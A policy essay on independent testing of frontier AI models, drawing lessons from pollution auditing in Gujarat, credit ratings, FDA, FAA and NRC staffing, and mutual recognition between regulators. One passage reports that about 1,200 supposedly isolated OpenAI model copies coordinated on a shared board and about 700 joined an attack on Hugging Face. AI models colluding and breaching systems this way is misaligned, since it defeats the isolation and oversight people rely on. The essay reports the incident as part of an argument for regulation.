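The evidence is much better on what happens when companies choose and pay their own testers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory used to hire its own auditor and negotiate the price.

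Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the others, the experiment changed several things at once:

- A lottery decided which auditor each factory got.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
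- Independent engineers returned to some factories, without warning the auditors, and repeated their measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

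The Gujarat experiment gives clearer evidence than case histories can. Volkswagen fooled the EPA as well as Europe's manufacturer-paid testers, so nobody can tell from that scandal how much the payment mattered. In Gujarat, factories were assigned to the new system at random, and the engineers' measurements showed which reports were false. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same season and reported more honestly at the factories that had not hired them, so the difference can't come from the new system attracting more honest people.

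Assigning auditors by lottery helps because a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose ten auditors serve 100 factories, 60 of which break the limit, and one of the auditors passes every factory. If the factories choose, all 60 offenders can hire that auditor. If a lottery gives each auditor ten factories, the lenient one will get about six offenders. Catching those six still requires back-checks, in which engineers repeat some of the auditor's readings. If they repeat one reading in five, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 11 percent chance of escaping detection.

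The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because each factory got all of them or none. A lottery without back-checks might achieve much less. The regulator could also fine or close a factory, so a true report had consequences.

### Credit ratings and AI evaluators

The AI companies that have agreed to hire outside safety auditors would be paying their own testers, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. The Council on Foreign Relations compares such arrangements to credit ratings. Companies that sell bonds pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed.

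The crisis by itself is weak evidence about the effect of who pays, since the agencies also used poor models of the housing market. An earlier change at Standard & Poor's is better evidence. Until 1974 investors paid for its ratings, while its rival Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it too began to charge the companies, and then the difference disappeared.

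Some AI evaluators already refuse payment from developers. METR took none for its investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 copies of the models, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

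The three researchers had far too much evidence to read themselves, including more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They gave much of the work to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, and ran them on about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model they used came from the same family as those in the attack (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). The researchers warned that relying on OpenAI's credits could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, 2026).

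The credits may be a smaller problem than METR's need to be invited back. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact anything that wasn't already public. In a footnote, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It is unusually candid in admitting that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI let the researchers return twice and gave them more data when they asked. But an evaluator that takes no money can still lose its access, much as one of Gujarat's auditors could lose a client.

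A common fund would therefore have to determine who does the testing as well as who pays. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and that the best ones be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from industry and assign the audits.

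The weakest part of the Federation's plan is that the fee would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Accreditation alone would not be enough either. California's legislature passed a bill in August that requires the state to certify independent testers by January 2028, but a developer that is free to choose among certified testers can still pick the most lenient.

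Raising the money should not be difficult. If developers released 20 major models a year and paid a fee like the FDA's $4.3 million for each, the fees would total $86 million, more than eight times the reported budget of the American AI centre. The fund could buy computing power at the normal price, so investigators would not need free credits from the company they are investigating. The Council would spend industry money on shared testing tools and none of it on setting standards.

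A lottery would work less well for AI than it did in Gujarat because there are few qualified evaluators. With only three, a lenient one would still get about a third of the models. Back-checks would therefore matter more, and they should cost less than sending engineers to repeat measurements at a chimney. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the automated tests on the same version of the model, and the fund could stop assigning work to any evaluator whose results repeatedly failed to match.

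AI testers will also have deadlines. The industry-funded body that Google DeepMind's chief executive proposed in July would have up to 30 days to test a model before release. The FDA's experience suggests letting testers extend that period once if they find something serious in its last week. A model should not go on sale just because the time has run out, as a new drug could between 1938 and 1962.

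## Recruiting and keeping engineers against industry pay

Fees can pay for more testers, but a regulator still has to find people who can do the work and persuade them to accept less than a company would pay. It needs fewer engineers than the company does. Boeing needs thousands to design an airliner, while the FAA needs enough to know what to ask in each field and recognise a bad answer.

A regulator needs more than one expert in each specialty, because people leave. Suppose it has one expert in each of 12 specialties, and 7 percent of its staff leave in a year. The chance that at least one specialty loses its only expert is 58 percent. With two experts in each, the chance that any specialty loses both is about 6 percent. If 15 percent of staff leave, those chances rise to 86 percent and 24 percent.

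Headcount is therefore a poor guide to whether an agency can do its job, and some agencies have been slow to find out which skills they lack. In 2014 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General told the Senate that NHTSA had still not worked out how many defect investigators it needed or what skills they should have. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Safety* (2020) that the FAA did not regularly check its inspectors and engineers for missing skills. Until recently, NRC managers could not tell who across the agency had completed a particular technical qualification.

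### Vacancies, turnover and pay

The agencies and their auditors publish different measures, so the figures below don't rank them.

| Agency | Staff | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Safety inspectors | 2025 financial year | 338 hired, 424 left |
| FAA | Safety engineers | 2025 financial year | 60 hired, 91 left |
| FDA | Drug inspectors | November 2021 to June 2024 | Vacancy rate rose from 9 to 16 percent |
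| NHTSA | All staff | 2025 to 2026 | Fell from 782 to 590 |
| NRC | Permanent staff | January 2025 to April 2026 | 59 joined, 510 left |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026) reports that the agency has lost the equivalent of about 18 percent of its January 2025 staff, roughly twice its usual rate of 7 percent a year. Two-thirds of those who left retired, and several senior leaders went to industry. In exit surveys, departing staff most often blamed pay, stress and limits on working from home.

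High turnover also leaves an agency with more beginners. GAO estimates that a new FDA inspector may need two to three years of training. If 7 percent of inspectors leave each year and the agency replaces them with beginners, about a sixth of its inspectors will be in training at any time. At 15 percent, about a third will be. The FDA was close to the 15 percent case before the 2025 cuts. According to MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025), the agency hired 105 inspectors between 2022 and 2024 and lost about as many, from a pool of about 230. About a third of the pool lacked the experience to inspect a foreign factory alone.

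The clearest figures on pay also come from the FDA, which reported in 2018 that salaries in ten essential occupations were at least 20 percent below the private-sector average. But higher salaries would solve only part of the problem for inspectors, who also complain about travel, training and workload. Some spend as many as 15 weeks a year abroad.

### What the remedies achieved

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 let the FDA set its own pay for many scientific and technical staff. According to GAO's *FDA Workforce* (2022), a scientist without executive duties could earn up to $235,553 in 2021, compared with $172,500 on the ordinary federal scale, and a few executives could earn up to $400,000. The FDA could also appoint people without advertising the job or applying outdated qualification standards. Under the ordinary rules, it might have to reject a pharmacologist with a relevant doctorate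 for having taken too few undergraduate chemistry courses.

By October 2021 the FDA had 1,150 people on the new scale, but an earlier analysis found that most people on it already worked for the agency when they joined it. Their pay was still below market rates, especially in senior jobs. Retention had improved since 2018, though officials conceded that the pandemic economy and working from home might explain this. RAPS reported that the FDA later extended the scale to all its inspectors. In July 2025 the agency could not tell GAO whether higher pay and help with student loans were keeping the inspectors who check clinical trials. The scale probably helped the agency keep some specialists, but nobody has measured how many.

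The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC similar but narrower powers. According to PolicyRisk, the NRC can fill up to 210 special posts at a time, with salaries capped at a senior federal pay level and hiring bonuses of up to $25,000. Exchange Monitor reports that the agency expected to spend $2.3 million to $5.5 million on hiring and raises. If the full $5.5 million went to raises of $50,000 a year, it would cover 55 people for two years.

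When senators asked how it had used its new powers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported only 27 direct hires since October 2024 and gave no figures on pay (*August Senate EPW Request*, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NRC already had its own version of direct hiring, so some of those hires may not have depended on the Act. The NRC's retention payments have also begun to push senior staff's total pay up to legal limits.

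Fees have done more to increase staff numbers. GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* shows that the FDA's staff for human drugs grew from the equivalent of 2,996 full-time employees in 2008 to 7,542 in 2024, and that fees paid for most of the growth. The FDA also promised the industry that it would hire 352 people for drug review between 2023 and 2027. Companies that want quick reviews have a reason to hold it to that promise.

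Agencies can also borrow experts, as NHTSA did from NASA, or bring in scientists from universities and nonprofits for up to four years under a federal exchange law. Temporary fellows made up about 4 percent of the FDA's workforce in 2021. Borrowed staff have recent knowledge, but when they leave, the agency loses the experience they gained there.

The NRC trains beginners in an 18-month apprenticeship that includes work at a regional office or nuclear site. It planned to take 30 apprentices in July 2026, its largest group so far. But even at the usual attrition rate, an agency of 2,500 people loses about 175 a year.

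The FAA hires most of its safety staff in mid-career. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, they join at an average age of 46, and those in safety-critical jobs retire at an average age of 66. The FAA offers some inspectors $25,000 to join if they agree to stay for three years. An agency that can't match industry's highest salaries may still attract experienced people who want a secure job.

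A regulator can also offer work that no company can. An FDA reviewer sees unpublished trials from competing companies and helps decide whether patients get a drug. Professional associations told GAO that the FDA's public-health mission attracts their members.

### Moving between regulator and industry

People who join a regulator from industry bring knowledge that the regulator would struggle to teach. An engineer who has worked for an aircraft manufacturer knows which tests companies find hard to pass and where they might hide a weak result in a long document. Moves from the regulator to industry are a greater worry, because a reviewer who hopes for a job at a drug company might avoid offending it.

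Bien and Prasad (2016, *BMJ*) traced 55 FDA reviewers who had worked on drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. Piller (2018, *Science*) looked at 16 medical examiners who had left the FDA after working on 28 drug approvals and found that 11 were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated.

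Neither study shows that anyone was lenient. Cancer specialists who leave the FDA have few other places to use what they know, so many would join drug companies even if all of them had been strict. A better test is whether officials treat their future employers differently from other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) tested this with American patent examiners and found that they granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

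But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the American financial regulator who later joined private law firms had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively. Tough enforcement may have helped them advertise their skill. Either study would be hard to repeat at the FDA, where teams review each drug and one reviewer handles few applications a year.

Federal law restricts what former officials do more than where they work. They may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they handled personally, such as an application. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. For two years, an airline may not use a former FAA inspector who oversaw it as its representative to the agency. A drug reviewer can still join a company the day after leaving the FDA and advise it privately.

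The more useful rule applies before officials leave and requires anyone discussing a job with a company to step aside from decisions that affect it. The rule covers the period when the temptation to favor the company is greatest, but it also removes an expert from the work. In July Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FDA, asked GAO to find out how many staff had withdrawn from reviews for this or other reasons.

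A long ban on former regulators joining industry would probably do more harm than good. It would deter specialists who expect to return to better-paid work after a few years, and the evidence of leniency at safety regulators is too weak to justify losing them.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In 2025 the federal government cut these agencies' staff faster than industry had ever hired them away. The FDA dismissed about 3,500 people that April, and others retired or accepted payment to resign. According to Pallone's letter, the agency's staff had fallen by a total of 4,550, or almost 22 percent, by April 2026. By May it had hired only 350 of the 3,200 reviewers and investigators it sought.

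Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that the layoffs had spared reviewers and inspectors, but people also left in other ways. BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA* reports that staffing fell by 13 percent at the drug centre and 14 percent at the biologics centre from July to September 2025. The FDA told the industry that it had covered some of the severance pay with drug companies' fees, which are meant to fund reviews.

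Drug reviews did not slow much at first. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) describes an Endpoints News analysis, which found that the FDA met nearly all its deadlines for the 53 new drugs it approved in 2025. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but the analysis covers only approved drugs, not applications still under review, and many of the reviews began before the staff left.

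Deadlines also measure speed, while a bad decision may take years to lead to a withdrawal or a new warning. Lawyers and consultants who deal with the FDA's medical device centre told MedTech Dive that its feedback had become inconsistent, which may be an earlier sign of trouble.

The evidence on inspections is stronger, but most of it predates the cuts. GAO had found that the FDA could carry out fewer inspections because it had lost inspectors. The layoffs then removed staff who booked inspectors' travel, and the agency had to rehire some of them.

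NHTSA lost about a quarter of its staff, but its defect investigations were already slow before the cuts. In a sample from 2018 and 2019, 26 of 27 missed the agency's own time targets, according to Insurance Journal. Measuring the effect of the cuts will require comparing how long similar investigations took before and after them.

At the NRC, 112 people accepted the government's offer of paid leave followed by resignation, including six senior resident inspectors in one region. The agency let every employee apply, however critical their job. An offer open to everyone is a poor way to shrink a technical agency, because the people who can most easily find another job have the most reason to take it. In May 2026, Commissioner Matthew Marzano said staffing was at its lowest in well over a decade, while the agency had never had more work.

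### Pay at government AI institutes

The Council on Foreign Relations expects an AI regulator's scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. Most of them work in the private sector, where pay is far higher. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000) a year. Ordinary federal salaries in the United States top out just below $200,000. In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, not counting salaries.

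None of the four regulators has reported a pay gap close to that size. If an FDA scientist earns 20 percent less than the private average, industry pays 1.25 times as much. OpenAI's average share award alone was about eight times the British institute's highest advertised salary. A few large awards can raise an average, and the shares could lose value, so a typical tester would give up less. The gap would still be several times the size of the one Congress created a special pay scale to narrow.

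The British institute had just over 100 technical staff in 2025, when OpenAI alone employed about 4,000 people. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification unit was similarly outnumbered, but the FAA could recruit engineers from a large, old industry, while few people anywhere have tested a frontier model.

The British institute has hired well despite industry's higher pay. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI to senior technical posts. It can offer testers a chance to influence government policy and access to unreleased models from several competing developers, which none of those developers can offer. These benefits may work better for an institute of 100 people than for a regulator that needs several hundred and has to keep them for years.

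An American AI regulator should therefore have a pay scale like the FDA's from the start. Paying 100 testers $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, less than half of what fees the size of the FDA's would raise on 20 models. The testers would still earn much less than at OpenAI, so the regulator should expect many to leave after two or three years and make sure at least two people understand each kind of test.

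Shares may be a harder problem than salaries. An engineer who leaves a developer for the government may own millions of dollars' worth of the developer's shares. Federal conflict-of-interest law would normally bar that engineer from working on the developer's models until the shares were sold, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. The regulator could require new recruits to sell within a fixed period and assign them to other developers' models until then. Federal law already lets officials who have to sell shares because of a conflict of interest postpone the tax on their gains.

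## Relying on another country's regulator

A regulator that can't hire enough specialists can sometimes use work that another country's regulator has already done. Under mutual recognition, each regulator accepts the other's specified findings as its own. Under reliance, a regulator uses another's findings but makes its own decision. In a joint review, regulators examine the same application together and then decide separately. Regulators can also exchange information without committing to accept each other's findings.

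| Arrangement | What the second regulator accepts | Who answers for the decision | How it checks that trust is justified | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Specified findings, without repeating the work | Each regulator, for its own market | It assesses the other agency in advance | US–EU inspections of drug factories |
| Reliance | Findings, as evidence | The regulator that relies on them | It reads the other's full assessment of each product | British approval of medicines |
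| Joint review | Shared questions and analysis | Each regulator, separately | Its reviewers work on the same application | Cancer drugs in Project Orbis |
| Exchange of information | Nothing automatically | Each regulator, separately | Its staff judge each document | US–Canadian work on a small reactor |

None of these arrangements relieves the manufacturer of liability for a faulty product. A government that allows a dangerous drug onto its market because a foreign regulator approved it will also have to explain that decision to its own public.

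### Factories, medicines and a reactor

The United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's drug-factory inspections in 1998, but never fully put the agreement into effect, and tried again in 2017. According to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), the FDA assessed each EU country's authority separately. FDA staff watched EU auditors examine the authority against 78 indicators, then reviewed its conflict-of-interest rules, training records and sample inspection reports. The authority's procedures did not have to match the FDA's, but it needed legal powers, trained inspectors and enough money.

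The FDA began observing these audits after an invitation in September 2014, and recognised the last country, Slovakia, in July 2019. Experienced regulators therefore took nearly five years to establish trust in each other. The FDA also needed permission from Congress to share trade secrets from inspections without the company's consent, which Congress gave in 2012.

The agreement covers routine factory inspections, not drug approval, and either side may still inspect any factory itself. If the two sides disagree about a factory, each can take its own enforcement action. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) says human vaccines remain outside the agreement for now. But importers in the EU no longer have to retest medicines made and tested in the United States.

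Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, relies on other agencies' judgments of the drugs themselves. Since January 2024, a company has been able to apply using an approval from one of seven foreign regulators, including the FDA and the EMA. Under the September 2025 version of the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, the company must submit every version of the foreign regulator's assessment report and disclose any refusal by the other six. The MHRA's supplementary guidance allows the company to redact only personal information.

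The MHRA aims to decide simple cases in 60 days. It allows 110 days for harder ones, such as the first drug of its kind, compared with 210 days for an ordinary application. It can still reject a drug if the evidence is weak.

The foreign regulator must have done a full review of its own. Without this rule, Britain could accept an approval from Singapore that was based on one from Australia, and all three approvals would depend on a single review.

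Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, lets regulators in different countries review the same cancer drug at the same time. The FDA now has eight partners, including Australia, Brazil, Japan and the UK, according to FDA's *Project Orbis*. Under the procedure in FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*, FDA reviewers or the sponsor propose a drug, the partners choose whether to take part, and the sponsor authorises the FDA to share the sponsor's data with them. Reviewers hold regular calls and usually show one another their questions before sending them to the sponsor. The FDA also shares its data analysis with the partners.

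Each agency then makes its own decision on its own timetable. In the first review, Canada approved the treatment for a slightly different use than Australia and the United States did. A small agency that sees the FDA's analysis early may be inclined to follow it, so agreement among the partners is weaker evidence than agreement among regulators that worked separately.

The NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) cooperate on the BWRX-300, a small reactor that power companies plan to build in Ontario and Tennessee. Under CNSC and NRC's *Collaboration on GE Hitachi's BWRX-300 Design* (2022), the companies suggest topics and the regulators agree on a work plan for reviewing them. NRC's *Collaborative Projects* lists fuel, containment and structural design among the topics the regulators have covered. Britain's nuclear regulator joined the collaboration in 2024.

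The charter's ultimate goal is for the regulators to review safety jointly or accept each other's technical conclusions, but it leaves licensing decisions to each country. *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too* (Wald, 2025) reports that NRC officials ruled out joint licensing decisions because the two countries have different laws.

Canada licensed construction of the Ontario reactor in April 2025. The NRC approved construction of a reactor in Tennessee in September 2026, after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). Cooperation may have saved time, but the president had also ordered the NRC to decide faster.

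Wald also reports that the NRC trained Canadian reviewers and gave them the computer codes it uses to analyse this type of fuel. That saved the Canadians work, but any error in the codes may now affect both regulators' analyses.

### Why American cars are an exception

Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, when one country approves a type of brake, headlamp or seat belt, other participating countries accept the approval without retesting. Members include the EU, Japan and Australia. The United States has stayed out because its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA therefore issues no approvals for other countries to recognise, and under American law a foreign approval can't replace the manufacturer's certification. In 1998 the United States joined a separate agreement, under which countries develop common technical standards without recognising each other's approvals.

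In August 2025 the United States and the EU said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. If Europe accepted American cars on that basis, it would mainly be trusting the manufacturers.

### How Europe accepted the 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators use a mixture of recognition and reliance. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it, and other authorities then "validate" the certificate. *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes three ways that EASA and the FAA handle each other's approvals. For some products, one agency's approval is automatically valid in the other's system. For others, the second agency issues its own approval without a technical review. For the rest, the agencies agree on a work plan in which the second agency examines the riskiest features and relies on the first for the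 others.

Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency concentrated on highlighted new features, such as the engines, wing spoilers and cockpit displays. MCAS, the software that later contributed to both crashes, was "not adequately highlighted" as new or critical. EASA approved the aircraft in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. That October, Aviation Today (2017) reported that the agencies had agreed to accept more of each other's approvals without a technical review, and to check samples to see if the agreement was working.

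After the Lion Air crash in 2018, Europe's regulator, EASA, again relied on the American FAA by endorsing its new instructions for pilots the day they came out.

After the Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019, foreign regulators acted without waiting for the FAA. China grounded the MAX the next day. EASA and many others followed on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

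The other regulators did not yet know what had caused the second crash, but they could see without Boeing's data that the MAX's record was alarming enough to justify acting. If a safe new airliner had one fatal crash in three million flights, the chance of two or more in its first 500,000 flights would be about 1 percent.

### Whether reliance spread the error

The mistake began with Boeing's description of the aircraft, which misled FAA engineers, and it spread to Europe because EASA relied on the FAA. A second regulator that depends on the same description may miss the same fault. Suppose two agencies each miss 10 percent of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of those faults will get past both. But if half of each agency's misses happen because the manufacturer misled both, about 5 percent will.

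Europe's own checks had also failed. During the original approval, EASA had looked at how Boeing applied the wiring rules, but it came to light only in the reviews after the crashes that the wires controlling the tail did not comply. A failure in one bundle could have moved the stabiliser without a command from the pilots.

Before letting the MAX fly again, EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review. Its pilots flew the aircraft and used Boeing's simulator, and its auditors examined Boeing and the company that supplied the flight-control computer. EASA found that the results of some simulated failures did not match those in Boeing's documents, and that the faults in Boeing's safety assessments extended beyond MCAS.

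EASA's head, Patrick Ky, said the agency "did not rely on others" for flight tests and simulator sessions, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). But according to a footnote in EASA's report, the agency relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic had limited its access to the simulator.

The review led to nearly the same requirements as the FAA's. Aviation Today (2021) reported two exceptions. EASA explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning, and it banned certain high-precision landing approaches because its simulator tests did not adequately support them. The similarity is reassuring, but the agencies had worked closely together, so their reviews were not fully independent of each other.

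The FAA published its final approval of the MAX on 20 November 2020, and EASA cleared it on 27 January 2021. Europe's airlines waited less than ten weeks longer than American ones, including four weeks of public consultation. That delay was short compared with the 20-month American grounding, although the comparison leaves out the cost of EASA's staff and of Boeing's work in answering them. China took longer, setting its conditions in December 2021. Its airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX only in January 2023, possibly in part because of trade disputes.

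A full second review of every aircraft would take far more work. In AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021), Ky acknowledged that greater independence would take more effort, but said EASA would increase its involvement in American projects. EASA and the FAA are still looking for more approvals they can accept without review, and in March 2026 EASA published new documents on low-risk products. This is a good use of scarce engineers as long as EASA checks for itself which features are risky, which it had not done with MCAS.

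### Cooperation among AI institutes

The AI institutes mostly exchange methods. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

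Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and make results comparable. Their next guidance will cover AI agents. Common methods help prepare countries to rely on each other's regulators.

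Some institutes have gone further and tested models together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Members of the network have also run the same tests in ten languages. These exercises resemble the joint reviews in Project Orbis, except that they don't end in a decision to approve or reject a model.

Joint review suits AI better than Britain's procedure for medicines, which starts only after another regulator has approved the drug. Developers often release a model in many countries on the same day, so a regulator that waited for another's decision would act too late. The need for secrecy will limit who can take part in joint reviews. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive test questions, such as those on biological weapons. Before sharing such material, an institute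 could check that its partner can protect confidential information, as the FDA did with European authorities.

The Council on Foreign Relations expects the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international AI standards. It is referring to proposals modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision and is funded by those firms.

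Industry funding alone is not a convincing reason for allies to refuse to rely on an American AI testing body. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's work, yet Britain relies on its approvals and the EU accepts its inspections. But the FDA is a government agency with legal powers, and the EU assessed it before accepting those inspections. Allies could judge an American AI testing body by the criteria the FDA used to assess European regulators. Regardless of its funding, a body would fail if it could test models only when companies agreed and had no power to act on its findings.

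Allies may also doubt that the American institute is neutral. In February 2026 NIST said the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal in diplomacy, but it gives allies reason to ask for full transcripts and to repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model, especially when an American company would benefit from the result.

Even if allies accept American test results, they should keep the legal power to suspend an AI model in their own countries. China and Europe could ground the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did because they had kept the power to do so when they approved the plane. Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to suspend a model.

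## Whether these precedents apply to AI models

In 2026, AI executives, researchers and members of Congress proposed regulating frontier models much as governments already regulate aircraft, drugs or stockbrokers. Each proposal copies only part of the older system it is named after, and the parts left out can matter more than the name.

### What the 2026 proposals copy

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

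The detailed framework that Anthropic published at the same time would give a regulator less power than the FAA has. A developer could release a model without first getting a certificate. An independent evaluator would regularly review the company's risk reports, and an agency could fine the company, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers several optional limits on these powers. Under one, the agency could act only if the reports or the evaluation were inadequate or identified a significant risk of catastrophe, so it could not act solely because its own engineers thought a model was dangerous.

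In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded brokerage regulator. Under his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, and would eventually write secret ones that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

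FINRA is an odd precedent for testing products, because it licenses brokers and examines their firms but does not approve the shares they sell. Hassabis mainly copies the way it is funded and its legal position under a federal agency. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, reports complaints that FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. In the first year after it gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk, it labelled none. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities lawyers, counted at least 13 that deserved the label. One year is too short to show that FINRA labelled none because of its industry funding.

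In October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval process like the FDA's for AI models. This is the most demanding of the comparisons. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use whose benefits could be weighed against its risks.

Other proposals would license private testers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, set out one version in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, shortly before he joined OpenAI. Government-licensed auditors would check whether developers follow their own safety plans. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had just proposed a very similar scheme in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The FAA uses designees in a similar way, but they apply the FAA's rules, while these auditors would begin with rules the developer wrote. Ball accepts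 this criticism but replies that nobody yet knows how to write excellent rules, and that developers are best placed to write good ones.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An unsigned draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The signed order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence.

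Observers interpreted Trump's executive order differently. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took it as a sign that the administration had little desire to regulate. Kristian Stout, a critic of licensing, approved of the voluntary approach but warned in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that secret benchmarks could still let officials act as gatekeepers.

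Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration agreed to a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

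Ball argued on 26 June that the order had created a mandatory licence, though it was called voluntary. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get one. He expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard.

Ball was right that the companies no longer had a free choice, though this was due more to the export controls than to the order. His prediction was too gloomy, since the government cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks. But it did so about a month before finishing its testing framework, which supports his complaint about the missing requirements. The government had copied the FDA's power to refuse approval, but not its published standard of evidence or a sponsor's right to a hearing.

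### The argument by analogy

Most of these proposals rest on a comparison that their supporters seldom spell out. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Testing before release reduced harm from the older products.
2. It worked because regulators could define the product, the tests predicted how it would behave in use, and the state could see what companies were doing and stop them.
3. Frontier models have these features, or governments and developers can give them these features.

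If all three are true, testing AI models before release should reduce harm too. If the third is false, regulation could still help, but governments should copy something other than premarket approval.

### Whether testing reduced harm

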